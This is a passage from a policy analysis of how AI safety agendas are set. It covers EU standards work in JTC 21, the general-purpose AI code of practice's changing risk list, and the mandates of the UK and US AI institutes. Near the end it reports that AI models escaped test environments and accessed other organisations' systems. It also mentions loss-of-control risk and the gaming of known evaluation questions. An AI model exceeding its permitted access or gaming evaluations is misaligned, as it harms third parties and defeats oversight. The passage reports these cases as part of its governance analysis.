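| Request | The Commission | The Commission, by leaving it out | Give their views beforehand |
| Drafting | Working-group experts, within the agreed scope | The working group, or the boards that register new projects | Send experts, propose text, lead a group |
| Public enquiry | Anyone, by commenting | The working group, when it deals with the comments | Comment |
| Formal vote | Nobody | National bodies, by rejecting the draft | Try to persuade national bodies |
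| Assessment | The Commission, by asking for changes | The Commission, by refusing the standard | Write to the Commission |
| Citation | Nobody | The Commission, after an objection | Ask a government or the Parliament to object |

The Commission has no vote, but it still influences the drafting. Seven of its officials follow JTC 21 as observers, and in February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed every draft and told the experts what was still missing. The experts have good reason to listen because the Commission can refuse their work.

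The four organisations cannot make such a threat. In slides for a seminar that CEN and CENELEC (2026) held in January 2026, the ETUC described its right to give a formal opinion on a standard as "nice to have" but with "limited teeth". The ETUC could influence the vote through the national bodies, but it would need an expert in each of 34 of them, which it does not have.

The four can still shape an agenda in other ways. Small Business Standards leads the working group that writes the standards on risk and quality management, and ANEC has experts in every working group. The water-company engineer who worries about stored passwords has none of this access. Unless her national body appoints her as an expert, her first chance to comment is the public enquiry, when the draft already has a scope and a structure.

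### Two counts of the same committee

CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of JTC 21's members, and their code of conduct tells participants not to reveal who else attends. Corporate Europe Observatory therefore compiled a list of 143 people by searching LinkedIn for anyone who said they belonged to the committee, or whom others described as a member, and adding a few from other websites.

| Group | People | Share |
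|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Others | 29 | 20% |

Companies and consultancies together made up 55 per cent. Nearly a quarter of the company representatives worked for American corporations, including four people each from Microsoft and IBM.

In March 2025 the committee also surveyed its own makeup, with a questionnaire from its task group on inclusiveness, which an ETUC representative chairs. The Commission told the Ombudsman that the results showed civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. About a year earlier, it had told Corporate Europe Observatory that industry was still the majority.

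Both counts could have been made in good faith, and consultants may explain much of the difference. A consultant who works alone could reasonably call himself independent, while Corporate Europe Observatory grouped consultants with companies because consultants need not disclose their clients. If seven of the 24 consultants had called themselves independent, the share of companies and consultancies would have fallen just below half. Some of the 24 are unlikely to have done so, since they worked for large firms such as Deloitte and Ernst & Young.

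The two methods may also have reached different people. The Commission put the number of experts at more than 200, so the LinkedIn search missed many of them. Corporate Europe Observatory saw no reason to expect a bias in who advertises membership, but a company that sells AI may well encourage its staff to mention it. The questionnaire could have the opposite bias. If the committee had 110 members from industry and 90 from elsewhere, and half of the industry members and two-thirds of the rest replied, people from outside industry would make up 52 per cent of the replies. The Commission gave no response rate, and the results are on a platform that requires a login.

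Some national bodies publish the membership of their mirror committees. These lists are better evidence than either count because the committees decide how a country votes. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, industry had more than half the seats in France, Britain and the Netherlands. Civil society had 4 per cent of the seats in France and two of 89 members in Britain. A company with offices in several countries can also join several national bodies. One expert recalled that people from seven countries who voiced similar opinions turned out to "have the same line manager".

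The Commission defends industry's large role by arguing that the work needs technical expertise and that companies are the main users of the standards. That argument is stronger for deciding how to measure a system's accuracy than for deciding how much discrimination a system should be allowed to produce. Galvagna (2023), in *Inclusive AI governance*, concluded that standards bodies seem to lack both the expertise and the legitimacy to interpret fundamental rights.

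### What participants report

Corporate Europe Observatory interviewed more than ten people active in AI standards, several of them anonymously. The group was already critical of industry's role and may have found people who shared that view, so the interviews can show what happens in standards meetings but not how often.

The interviewees described obstacles that could arise without anyone intending them. One expert from a non-profit waited nine months for access to the documents. Experts usually pay for their own travel. An officer of one national committee estimated that about twenty people really followed the work and at most five wrote the standards. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a longtime participant, said drafting often begins with an empty page and an open call for contributions. A company that already has an internal policy can submit it, and the others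 then argue about that text.

Public money covers part of the cost. On average, the Commission gives ANEC €1.37 million a year, ECOS €833,000 and the ETUC €366,000, but this has to pay for their work on all standards, from machinery to toys. The Commission found in its own evaluation that EU funding offset most of the four organisations' costs, but that the long process and a lack of specialist skills still held them back. None of the four represents academics, who depend on their universities or on other grants.

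Even so, the civil society and independent experts said they were influencing the drafts. The best-documented dispute in JTC 21 supports their claim, although Corporate Europe Observatory does not identify who first objected. The dispute was over whether to adopt ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation, as the standard on quality management. An expert who sat on both the European and the international committee said that large American companies pushed hard for its adoption. Others objected that it dealt with an organisation's processes, whereas the Act regulates products. The international definition of risk would also have let a company weigh harm to people's rights against its own profit.

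The argument delayed work on quality management by more than a year. JTC 21 then agreed to go through the international text line by line and depart from it where the Act required. The Commission separately ruled ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable, partly because the standard defined "risk" differently. According to the same expert, nobody on the international committee had challenged the definition until JTC 21 had to apply it to a law. The objection succeeded in a body where industry was strong, and the Commission's power to refuse the final standard probably helped.

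### The shortcuts of October 2025

CEN and CENELEC missed their first deadline, in April 2025, and a second in August. Their technical boards, which oversee all their committees, responded with three measures, as ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reported in November.

On 30 September the boards postponed every new proposal not directly linked to the Commission's request. The pause would last until the working groups had dealt with the enquiry comments on the requested standards. The boards acknowledged that some of the postponed proposals met a real market need. In mid-October they asked JTC 21 to have a small group of already active experts finish six of the most delayed drafts. They also allowed CEN and CENELEC to publish a standard without the formal vote if the enquiry vote was positive.

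The newsletter reports that some working-group experts raised concerns and that the committee's chair drew up an implementation plan to take account of them, but it does not list the concerns. The rules suggest some likely objections. One is that if only experts who are already active can join the drafting group, its members will mostly be people who could afford to be active. Another is that the working groups, which used to write the drafts, receive these six for information and final comments.

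Dropping the formal vote matters more. CEN and CENELEC explained that if the enquiry vote is positive and they skip the formal vote, they will deal with the enquiry comments in the next version of the standard. The engineer's test could therefore be left out of the first edition even if everybody agreed with her comment. A national body that likes most of a draft but wants one more test is in much the same position as Oregon's voters, because rejecting the text may mean waiting even longer for a standard.

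CEN and CENELEC replied that the measures were exceptional and temporary, and that they had consulted the four organisations before adopting them. They added that the working groups would still see each draft and that the enquiry would stay open to everyone. Delay also hurts the people the Act is meant to protect, so a consumer group might reasonably prefer an imperfect standard now to a better one in two years. But the need for speed does not explain why the comments have to wait for a second edition, when the same small group could have gone through the most serious ones before publication.

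### The Ombudsman's inquiry

In May 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory asked the Commission for the affiliations of JTC 21's experts and for the agendas and minutes of the working group on risk and quality management. Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman in July, and in August the Commission replied that it held no such documents. Corporate Europe Observatory wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants name their clients, make the minutes public and improve the balance of interests.

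The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry on 26 September. In her opening letter, Anjinho (2025) asked the Commission how it monitored the standards and asked to inspect its documents. In January 2025 the European Commission (2025) had told Corporate Europe Observatory that it was not responsible for the standards' content or for how the standards bodies produced them, but Anjinho cited a 2016 judgment in which the EU's Court of Justice relied on the Commission's detailed monitoring of such work. In its reply of February 2026 the Commission accepted that it had a central role before, during and after the drafting, although the technical content was still a matter for the standards bodies.

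The Commission conceded much less on disclosure. The Court had ruled in 2024 that the public must have access to harmonised standards that form part of EU law. The Commission argued that a draft has no legal effect until it is cited, so the ruling did not cover drafts, minutes or agendas, and that releasing them would harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests. It also refused to apply the rules it uses for its own expert groups, because their ban on conflicts of interest would exclude every company that makes AI systems. That is a sound objection to the ban but not to disclosure, since experts can name their employers and still take part.

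The reply also showed that some Commission officials can log in to JTC 21's files, but that the platform lists only the national body that appointed each expert. The Commission, which will approve the standards, therefore has no official record of whom the drafters work for.

Anjinho was not satisfied at first. In the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), a letter of 30 April, she wrote that important issues remained and asked for a meeting to discuss whether the Commission had the legal means to demand more openness.

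The European Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026 with a finding of no maladministration. According to her office's summary of the decision, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she found that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable and that it reviewed the standards' substance before approving them. She also encouraged the Commission to use the means it had to make those bodies more transparent, and made a series of suggestions. Her office's news item two days later, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), led with the request for more transparency.

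The decision clears the Commission but does not establish who dominates JTC 21, because the Ombudsman investigates EU institutions and CEN and CENELEC are private organisations. Her suggestions do not bind the Commission, so the minutes and the membership list may stay closed to the public.

### One standard and a later deadline

By October 2026 the Commission had cited one harmonised standard for the AI Act, EN 18286 on quality management, which was the subject of the long dispute over the international text. The Commission announced the citation on 19 October, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026). The other standards were still in development, although the measures of the previous autumn were meant to make the key ones available by the end of 2026.

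Most of the rules for high-risk AI systems were due to apply from August 2026. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, explains that an amending law adopted in May 2026 postponed them, partly because the standards were missing. The rules for uses such as employment, education and critical infrastructure now apply from 2 December 2027, and the rules for AI built into regulated products apply from 2 August 2028.

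This gives companies that dislike a strict draft a reason to stall. Under the original timetable, a missing standard would have left them facing the Act's vague requirements without any presumption of compliance. Instead, missing standards helped win them another sixteen months. Some of Corporate Europe Observatory's interviewees suspected that large companies had caused delays on purpose. In its amended request, the European Commission said it set a new deadline because the subject was technically complex and new. The dispute over ISO/IEC 42001 fits both explanations, since it would have ended sooner if either side had given way.

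The Act also created an Advisory Forum of companies and civil society, which the Commission must consult when preparing a request for standards. The forum came too late for both AI requests, because the Act's chapter on governance took effect only in August 2025. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the forum adopted its rules of procedure at its second meeting, on 16 November 2026. The members also elected two co-chairs, one from the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe to represent non-commercial views and one from a Portuguese AI company to represent commercial views. This gives civil society a more even balance with companies than it has in JTC 21, but the forum can only advise. It may be most useful for subjects that no request yet covers. At the November meeting, smaller groups discussed AI agents as a possible topic for its advice, which is the closest any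 of these bodies has publicly come to the engineer's problem.

In October 2026 the Commission also proposed changes to the general rules on standards. The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026) reports that the Commission wants to cut the average time for setting a standard from six years to four and to let other organisations contribute. It would also clarify when it may use "common specifications", a fallback for when a standard is not ready. A credible fallback would give companies less reason to stall, because they could no longer count on a missing standard to leave the details unsettled.

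### Whether anyone stopped a safety concern

No public document identifies a safety concern that JTC 21 or its boards kept from a decision. The record shows only unequal access when judged against the four conditions for a nondecision.

The postponement of new proposals comes closest to agenda control. The proposals had already been submitted, and the technical boards stopped them on a known date although they had full power to admit them. But the boards did not name the proposals, so outsiders can't tell whether any concerned safety or whether a similar one got through elsewhere. The boards said they wanted to finish overdue work first, which would make the cause a shortage of attention. The ETUC's newsletter mentions a proposal for a standard on measuring AI's environmental impact, which may fall outside the request. That proposal had been "approved with comments", and the newsletter does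 not say whether the pause applied to it.

The objection to the international definition of risk met the first condition, because experts voiced it, but nobody in JTC 21 stopped it. Apparently nobody had raised it on the international committee. The case shows that a concern can get through even when acting on it would cost large companies money.

The lack of a named case is weak evidence that none exists, because participants are not allowed to reveal who said what. An expert whose proposal failed in a working group would risk breaking the code of conduct by describing the debate. Some of the missing evidence probably exists in the "reconsideration requests" mentioned in the newsletter, in which experts ask the working group on risk management to look again at particular clauses. If CEN and CENELEC released those requests once the standard was in force, with each expert's employer and the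 group's answer, researchers could check whether requests that threatened suppliers failed more often than equally technical requests that did not.

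## How Europe's code of practice for AI models chose its list of risks

Makers of general-purpose AI models follow a code of practice instead of the standards that JTC 21 is writing. The code's drafts are public, so anyone can see which risks its writers listed, moved or dropped.

The AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce systemic risk from the most capable models, which it presumes to include any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. This duty is vague, and the code's safety chapter describes one way to meet it. Signing is voluntary, but ALLAI's *GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) describes the code as the default way for a company to show that it complies. A company that does not sign must still obey the Act and prove by other means that it does. The chapter's drafters assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would be covered.

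A signatory must assess every risk on the code's list. It must define measurable levels of danger for each one, test the model against them, and hold the model back if the risk is unacceptable. It has to do the same for an unlisted risk only if it concludes that its own model poses that risk.

### Who wrote the code

The European Commission's AI Office, which oversees these rules, appointed independent experts with no financial interest in the outcome. They chaired four working groups and wrote the text. Nearly 1,000 people attended the online opening session on 30 September 2024. The first consultation received 427 submissions, and participants sent 354 responses to the first draft and 336 to the second. Participants could comment, but the chairs and vice-chairs decided what to write, with legal advice from the AI Office.

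Companies that make the models also had their own workshops with the chairs. The European Commission explained in *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers* (2024) that the code was mainly addressed to these companies. It scheduled the first workshop for 23 October 2024, before the first draft came out. Other participants were to receive only high-level minutes. The chairs' plan for extra workshops with civil society appeared in March 2025, in the Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025).

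The American transport studies suggest that access before a first draft is valuable. In this case, early access did not keep discrimination off the list, because the first draft included it.

The comment form for that draft, the EU AI Office's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), gave people 500 characters, about 80 words, to say which risks the drafters should add. Answers about transparency and copyright could be four times as long. But the questions on technical risk assessment had the same short limit, and people could attach documents, so the form does not look designed to exclude any particular concern. The AI Office promised to keep the answers confidential, so outsiders cannot count who wanted discrimination on the list and who did not.

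### Four versions of the list

| Version | Main list of risks | Discrimination | Other risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | Cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks; loss of control; automated AI research; manipulation; discrimination | On the main list | Drafters suggest there may be more |
| Second draft, December 2024 | Cyber offence; CBRN; manipulation; discrimination; loss of human oversight | On the main list, if illegal and large-scale | A second list that companies must consider |
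| Third draft, March 2025 | Cyber offence; CBRN; manipulation; loss of control | On the second list | A second list "for potential consideration" |
| Final text, July 2025 | The same four | An example that companies must draw on | Companies must look for them by a set procedure |

The first row relies on summaries by two law firms, Latham & Watkins and DLA Piper (*EU AI Office publishes a first draft of the General-Purpose AI Code*). Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris (2025), in *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional*, trace the two tiers back to this first draft. Two of the three took part in the drafting, and the third had helped write the Act as a European Parliament adviser. The second tier became a formal list in the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), under the heading "Additional risks for consideration". The list included major accidents,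 invasions of privacy and sexual images of children.

The second draft still listed large-scale illegal discrimination among its five compulsory risks, although *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU* (Torchio and Goodger, 2025) says the draft made discrimination optional. The AI Office added a warning to that draft that the list might belong in the Office's own guidelines, because "systemic risk" had to mean the same thing for every company, including those that did not sign the code. The list stayed in the code, but the AI Office had made clear that it could take the decision about the list away from the drafters.

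The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) moved discrimination from the list of compulsory risks to a new second list. Critics called the second list optional, which was nearly right. Companies still had to assess any other systemic risk they could reasonably foresee, provided it was specific to the model's most advanced capabilities. But the drafters described these in their notes as risks that companies "may choose to assess and mitigate in the future". Companies had to define danger levels only for the four compulsory risks.

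The final text, published in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, kept the four risks and replaced the second list with a procedure. A signatory must now list risks that its model could pose to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must draw on examples that include discrimination, privacy, mental health and concentration of power, and take account of accidents, near misses and any relevant information from the AI Office. It then analyses each risk, decides which are systemic, and assesses those in the same way as the four.

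Torchio and Goodger welcomed this as the end of the tiers. However, a company has to assess the four risks whatever it thinks of them, while it can consider discrimination and conclude that it is not a systemic risk, because a systemic risk must still be specific to the most advanced capabilities. Torchio and Goodger say the company then has to document how it reached that conclusion and publish a summary.

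The water-company engineer's complaint could fail in the same way. The final text gives harm to critical infrastructure as an example, so a signatory should at least consider the risk of an AI agent that keeps passwords. But if older and weaker agents keep them just as readily, the signatory can say the risk is not specific to its most advanced model.

### The dispute over discrimination

The drafters gave two reasons for shortening the list in March 2025. They wanted to focus on risks specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. They also thought other laws dealt better with some of the risks they had removed, though they still called those risks serious.

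Their first reason comes from Article 3(65) of the Act, which sets three conditions for a systemic risk. The risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, because the models reach many people or could harm public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society. It must also be able to spread at scale, for example through products built on the model.

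On 25 March 2025, members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act wrote to the Commission in protest, joined by a representative of the Spanish presidency that had negotiated for the member states. As Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues summarise it, they argued that the large-scale adoption of AI models can be enough to create a systemic risk. Sixteen organisations and experts made a similar case in another letter, *Civil society's urgent warning*. Harris signed this letter too, as did Lazaro Cabrera's employer, the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe (CDT).

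The argument about adoption is weak as a reading of Article 3(65). Wide reach can satisfy the condition about impact, but the risk must also be specific to advanced capabilities. The negotiators' recollection of what they intended cannot remove a condition from the text they adopted. They have a better argument in Recital 110, which explains the definition and names harmful bias and discrimination as examples. A recital cannot create a duty, but it would be hard to defend a reading of the definition that always excluded one of the recital's examples.

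A risk can also be "specific" even if weaker models pose it. Weaker models can write propaganda and help hackers, yet the drafters kept manipulation and cyber offence on the list, presumably because more capable models make them worse. In *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), CDT argued that more capable models can make discrimination worse too, citing research in which larger models understood African-American English better but could also be more prejudiced against it. A finding about one dialect doesn't show that discrimination in general grows with capability, but it is the right kind of evidence for deciding whether a risk is "specific".

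The second draft is the hardest to reconcile with the drafters' explanation. They published the considerations they used to choose its five risks, and the first was whether a risk was specific to high-impact capabilities. So in December they applied much the same test and kept discrimination on the list. By March they had reached the opposite result, and they did not explain in their summary of the changes what new evidence or argument had persuaded them.

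The definition doesn't support their second reason, because it makes no exception for risks that other laws cover. CDT also found gaps in those laws. Suppose a model gives worse advice to people who write in a minority dialect, and hundreds of small firms build customer-service tools on it. Many of those tools would not count as high-risk under the Act, so its main protections for fundamental rights would not apply. The Digital Services Act requires risk assessments only from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million users in the EU. Each firm might have to discover the bias for itself, with limited information from the model's maker.

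The drafters are right that discrimination often depends on how people use a model, and an employer knows more than the model's maker about its own hiring. But that is a reason for both to check for discrimination, and civil society groups argued in their letter that the Act requires model makers to do so regardless of other companies' duties.

The letter also quotes the drafters' explanation, published alongside the third draft, that they wanted to make compliance "as easy as possible" by building on safety frameworks that many companies already used. According to the letter, all but one of those frameworks failed to deal meaningfully with human rights and child sexual abuse content. Starting from existing practice saves work, but it makes risks that companies have not been tracking less likely to be included.

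### How loss of control became compulsory

Loss of control was on the code's first list of risks by November 2024 and stayed on the compulsory list in every version, although the *Nature* editorial that Huw Price criticised in 2023 had objected to talk of an AI doomsday. The second draft called it "loss of human oversight" and merged it with automated AI research, but the drafters restored the old name after participants said it was clearer.

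Some of the drafters took the concern seriously. FAR.AI's talk *The EU Code of Practice* describes their backgrounds. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, chaired one of the groups. One of his vice-chairs, Nitarshan Rajkumar, had co-founded Britain's AI Security Institute, and other drafters came from that institute and from GovAI, a research centre on AI governance.

These backgrounds may help explain why loss of control was on the list from the start, but they don't explain why discrimination was removed, because the same people had listed it twice. Bengio had also edited the International AI Safety Report, which covers bias and privacy.

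The Act favored loss of control over discrimination. Recital 110 mentions both, but the requirement that a risk be specific to advanced capabilities fits loss of control much better, because even a simple model can discriminate, while a model that can't do much on its own is hard to lose control of. Much of the list therefore followed from a requirement that doesn't depend on which harm is more likely or already happening.

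Some participants objected to this emphasis. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, warned in *EU AI Act*, its comments on the first draft, that the effort spent on some categories would leave too few resources for risks with better recent evidence.

### An open defeat

The removal of discrimination from the list in March 2025 was an open defeat, not a nondecision, because the drafters considered it, had the power to keep it and published their reasons for removing it. CDT replied within a week, and the final text gave the critics part of what they wanted. The letters may have caused that change, though the timing alone does not prove it. Critics could object so quickly because they could compare the drafts, which outsiders cannot do with JTC 21's.

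The third draft would still have made nondecisions easier inside companies, because a company could have left discrimination unexamined without ever deciding it was unimportant. CDT pointed out that independent assessors had to examine only the risks the company had selected, so they had no duty to notice the omission. The final procedure makes it harder for a company to skip the question.

Lack of attention probably doesn't explain the removal of the entry on discrimination, because the drafters had already written it. Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues blamed pressure from companies. They reported that a participant in a workshop that month spoke of reducing demands on AI companies so that Europe would not miss out on innovation. They did not name the participant, so readers can't tell whether a drafter said this.

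Torchio and Goodger add that companies, particularly foreign ones, opposed strict measures and repeatedly said they might not sign. A company can weaken a voluntary code by refusing to sign it, while a campaign group can make no comparable threat. Drafters who wanted as many signatures as possible could have softened the text without being asked, much as Crenson thought politicians in Gary had deferred to U.S. Steel.

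But companies did not get everything they might have wanted. The third draft strengthened the requirement for independent assessment, and the final text kept it, with exceptions. When the text was finished in July 2025, the chairs were still urging the Commission to apply these duties only to risks specific to the most advanced capabilities. That suggests they believed their reading of the Act was correct, whether or not it also suited the companies.

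The record shows when discrimination moved and what reason the drafters gave, but not whether companies caused the change. The answers to the survey on the second draft and fuller minutes of the companies' workshops would help settle that. If companies had asked for the removal and nobody had offered a new legal argument, it would be much more likely that discrimination was excluded to serve the companies' interests. If the AI Office's lawyers had advised that discrimination failed the Act's test, that would suggest the screening was sound. The chairs mentioned "challenging legal constraints" in their final statement but did not describe them.

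### The list since August 2025

The Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025. The AI Office gave signatories a one-year grace period for new models and promised to be more lenient with fines. By September 2025, only one of the largest companies had refused to sign the code. Models already on sale have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

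The four compulsory risks had already begun to shape how companies might organise their work. METR's *Safety and Security Framework*, a template written for an imaginary AI developer and based mainly on the third draft, lists the same four as its known unacceptable risks. A company that copied the template would start with a plan for each of them but would have to add its own plan for discrimination.

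Torchio and Goodger expected the code's next review by 2027 and wanted discrimination added to the list then. The chairs had recommended a review about every two years, with emergency updates in very rare cases.

The AI Office can also act without reopening the list, because signatories must take account of relevant information it sends them or publishes. The engineer could therefore send the AI Office her evidence about stored passwords. But the code binds only the companies that sign it, so it does not oblige the AI Office to pass her evidence on.

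## What government AI institutes choose to test

Europe's code leaves most of the testing to the companies. Several governments have also set up institutes to test the most capable models themselves, beginning with Britain and the United States in November 2023. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) describes these two and Japan's as technical government bodies that focus on the safety of advanced AI and have no power to regulate. Decisions about an institute's mandate, money and staff largely determine what it tests, so it may never hold a vote on the question.

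### How a danger gets onto the list

Suppose an engineer at a water company asks an institute to test whether AI agents keep passwords after a job ends. If the institute's mandate is national security, an official can reply that a supplier's careless handling of passwords is a matter for another agency, without deciding whether her concern is justified.

Limited money and staff narrow the list further. In 2024, according to Araujo and colleagues, Britain's institute had around £100 million and dozens of researchers, while the American one had $10 million and about a dozen staff. People also tend to propose tests in fields they know, so an institute that has hired biologists and hackers will keep finding new things to test in those fields. If nobody there knows about waterworks, the engineer's letter may go unanswered.

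Testers also need access, and neither institute could force a company to provide a model. A company might give them the model without the software that turns it into an agent. If that software stores passwords, the testers would miss any flaw in how it protects them. Testers who depend on a company's goodwill may also avoid tests it would resent, though this would be very hard for an outsider to show.

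Institutes also need tests whose results somebody can score. For example, a model either breaks into a practice computer network or fails to. The engineer's concern is easy to test because a tester can give the agent a password for one job, start another job and check whether the agent uses it. It is much harder to test whether AI will concentrate power in a few companies, since the answer depends on markets and governments as well as on what a model can do in a laboratory.

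Past choices matter too, because running an existing test takes less work than building a new one. Suppose an institute has 12 testers who get ten working days with each new model, or 120 person-days, and its tests for hacking, biology and chemistry take up all of them. A password test would take only five person-days to run, but 60 to build. Between models, the testers are busy making the old tests harder, because newer models pass them too easily. The password test therefore never gets built, although nobody has decided against it.

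### Britain's institute changes its name

Mandates are easier to study than the other influences because governments usually publish them. On 14 February 2025, Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government's announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, listed the dangers the institute would concentrate on: chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. A new team would work with the Home Office to study criminal misuse. The institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

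Kyle also said that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. If they were right, the announcement ended little existing work. Months earlier, Araujo and colleagues had reported that critics accused such institutes of neglecting fairness and bias. But the announcement made later proposals harder to justify. A researcher who wanted a test for bias could previously argue that the institute had not got round to it, but now her colleagues could answer that the minister had ruled it out.

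Ten days later, Kyle (2025) explained the change in a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chaired the House of Commons committee on science and technology. He wrote that it matched what the public expected of such an institute, but cited no evidence. He said his department would address bias through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports work on remedying discrimination, and through its work on AI assurance. He did not mention testing the most advanced models under either. The department may therefore have been responsible for addressing bias without having the access needed to find it in a new model.

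The letter also covered risks missing from the announcement, which had dealt with what people might do with AI. Kyle told Onwurah that risks might come "from the models themselves" and that the country must not ignore them. Staff who wanted to study loss of control could cite that sentence, and so could the engineer, since nobody is misusing her agent when it keeps a password.

Kyle openly decided to leave out bias, much as discrimination was openly removed from Europe's compulsory list. He had the power to do so, announced the decision on a known date and gave reasons. A nondecision could still follow if a researcher proposed a test for bias and an official set it aside as out of scope without looking at it.

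### An American centre for "demonstrable risks"

On 3 June 2025, Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, announced that the American institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) uses the word "safety" only in the institute's old name. Lutnick complained that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation.

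| | Britain, February 2025 | United States, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Main dangers named | Chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud, child sexual abuse | Cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical weapons, foreign influence through adversaries' AI |
| Subjects excluded by name | Bias, freedom of speech | None |
| Dangers from the model itself | In the minister's letter only | Backdoors and covert behaviour, in connection with adversaries' systems |
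| Where excluded subjects go | The minister's department | No destination given |

CAISI's mandate was to test for "demonstrable risks", with cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as the three examples. The word "demonstrable" makes ease of measurement part of the mandate. This requirement is a reasonable defence against speculation, but testing is one of the main ways to demonstrate a risk. If the centre waits for a demonstration before it tests, somebody else has to produce the first one, probably with less access to the models.

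Lutnick excluded no subject by name, so critics had less to object to than in Britain. A researcher who wanted CAISI to test for loss of control could argue that the three dangers Lutnick named were only examples, but an official could also omit such tests without saying they were excluded.

The department also made CAISI the industry's main point of contact in government and told it to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by other countries. Officials with that job might hesitate to publish a result that would help a foreign government justify a rule. Nothing in the statement suggests that this had happened. Close contact with companies also has a benefit, since testing under voluntary agreements depends on their cooperation.

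### What outsiders could see in 2026

By mid-2026 Britain's AI Security Institute was part of the Cabinet Office, at the centre of government. It describes its mission as giving governments "a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced AI", and it also develops and tests ways to reduce those risks. The wording is broad enough to include bias, so an outsider could not tell from the mission statement alone that Kyle had excluded it.

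In June 2026, US President Trump signed an executive order on government access to powerful models. The order also created a new opening for concerns like the engineer's. CGTN (2026) reported that it told three agencies to set up a clearinghouse with companies and infrastructure operators to find and fix software weaknesses. A water company could take part and raise her complaint there if its managers thought it worth passing on.

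The framework for reviewing the models was harder to influence because the government kept it confidential. In September a group of advocates asked Trump to publish it and to develop it in the open (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). Some secrecy makes sense, because a company that knew the exact questions could train its model to pass, and details of a weapons test could help an attacker. But the government could publish the subjects of its tests without the questions, so that outsiders could more easily ask for subjects that are missing.

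### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses Trump's preferred name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of checks: controls on the models, an internal team that makes sure the controls work, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board.

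The accord gives cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats as examples of what the controls should cover, the same three that Lutnick had named. The signatories added that models should not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". Mascellino connected this addition with a series of incidents. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models reached the internet from a test environment and got into other organisations' systems, and Meta and OpenAI had disclosed incidents of their own.

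Unauthorised access was added to the list after incidents of it at three of the companies that signed. An agent that uses an old password on a new job is arguably also gaining unauthorised access. By September 2026 the engineer's concern would therefore have fitted the list's wording, even if nobody had read her letter.

The accord had no dates at first. The White House announced some after the companies met the administration's AI task force on 3 December, and Stan (2026) lists them in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*.

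| What each company promised | Due by |
|---|---|
| A safety-monitoring team of its own staff, an auditor from outside, and a published plan with dates for its technical controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Minimum standards for the controls and, if possible, a first check on compliance by independent board members | 31 January 2027 |

The commitments are voluntary, and Stan noted that the auditors have no date by which they must finish.

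The companies will probably write the standards themselves. According to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, the signatories promised "minimum internal standards for internal controls", which suggests that each will adopt its own. They also agreed to meet regularly to establish common standards and best practices.

The outside auditor has less influence over the agenda than the job title suggests. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes the accord, under which the auditor assesses whether the controls "are operating as intended". If a company never intended to check for kept passwords, an auditor who assessed only that would have nothing to report about them. CDT made a similar criticism of independent assessors under the third draft of Europe's code.

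The government is studying the risks separately. Gold (2026) reported in *White House's AI task force gets to work* that the task force adopted its charter on 15 October and had 120 days to finish its work. It commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and the control and accountability of models. The 120 days end in mid-February 2027, about two weeks after the companies' standards are due. If the advisers use all of that time, they will be recommending changes to standards that already exist, and the companies' text will stand by default.

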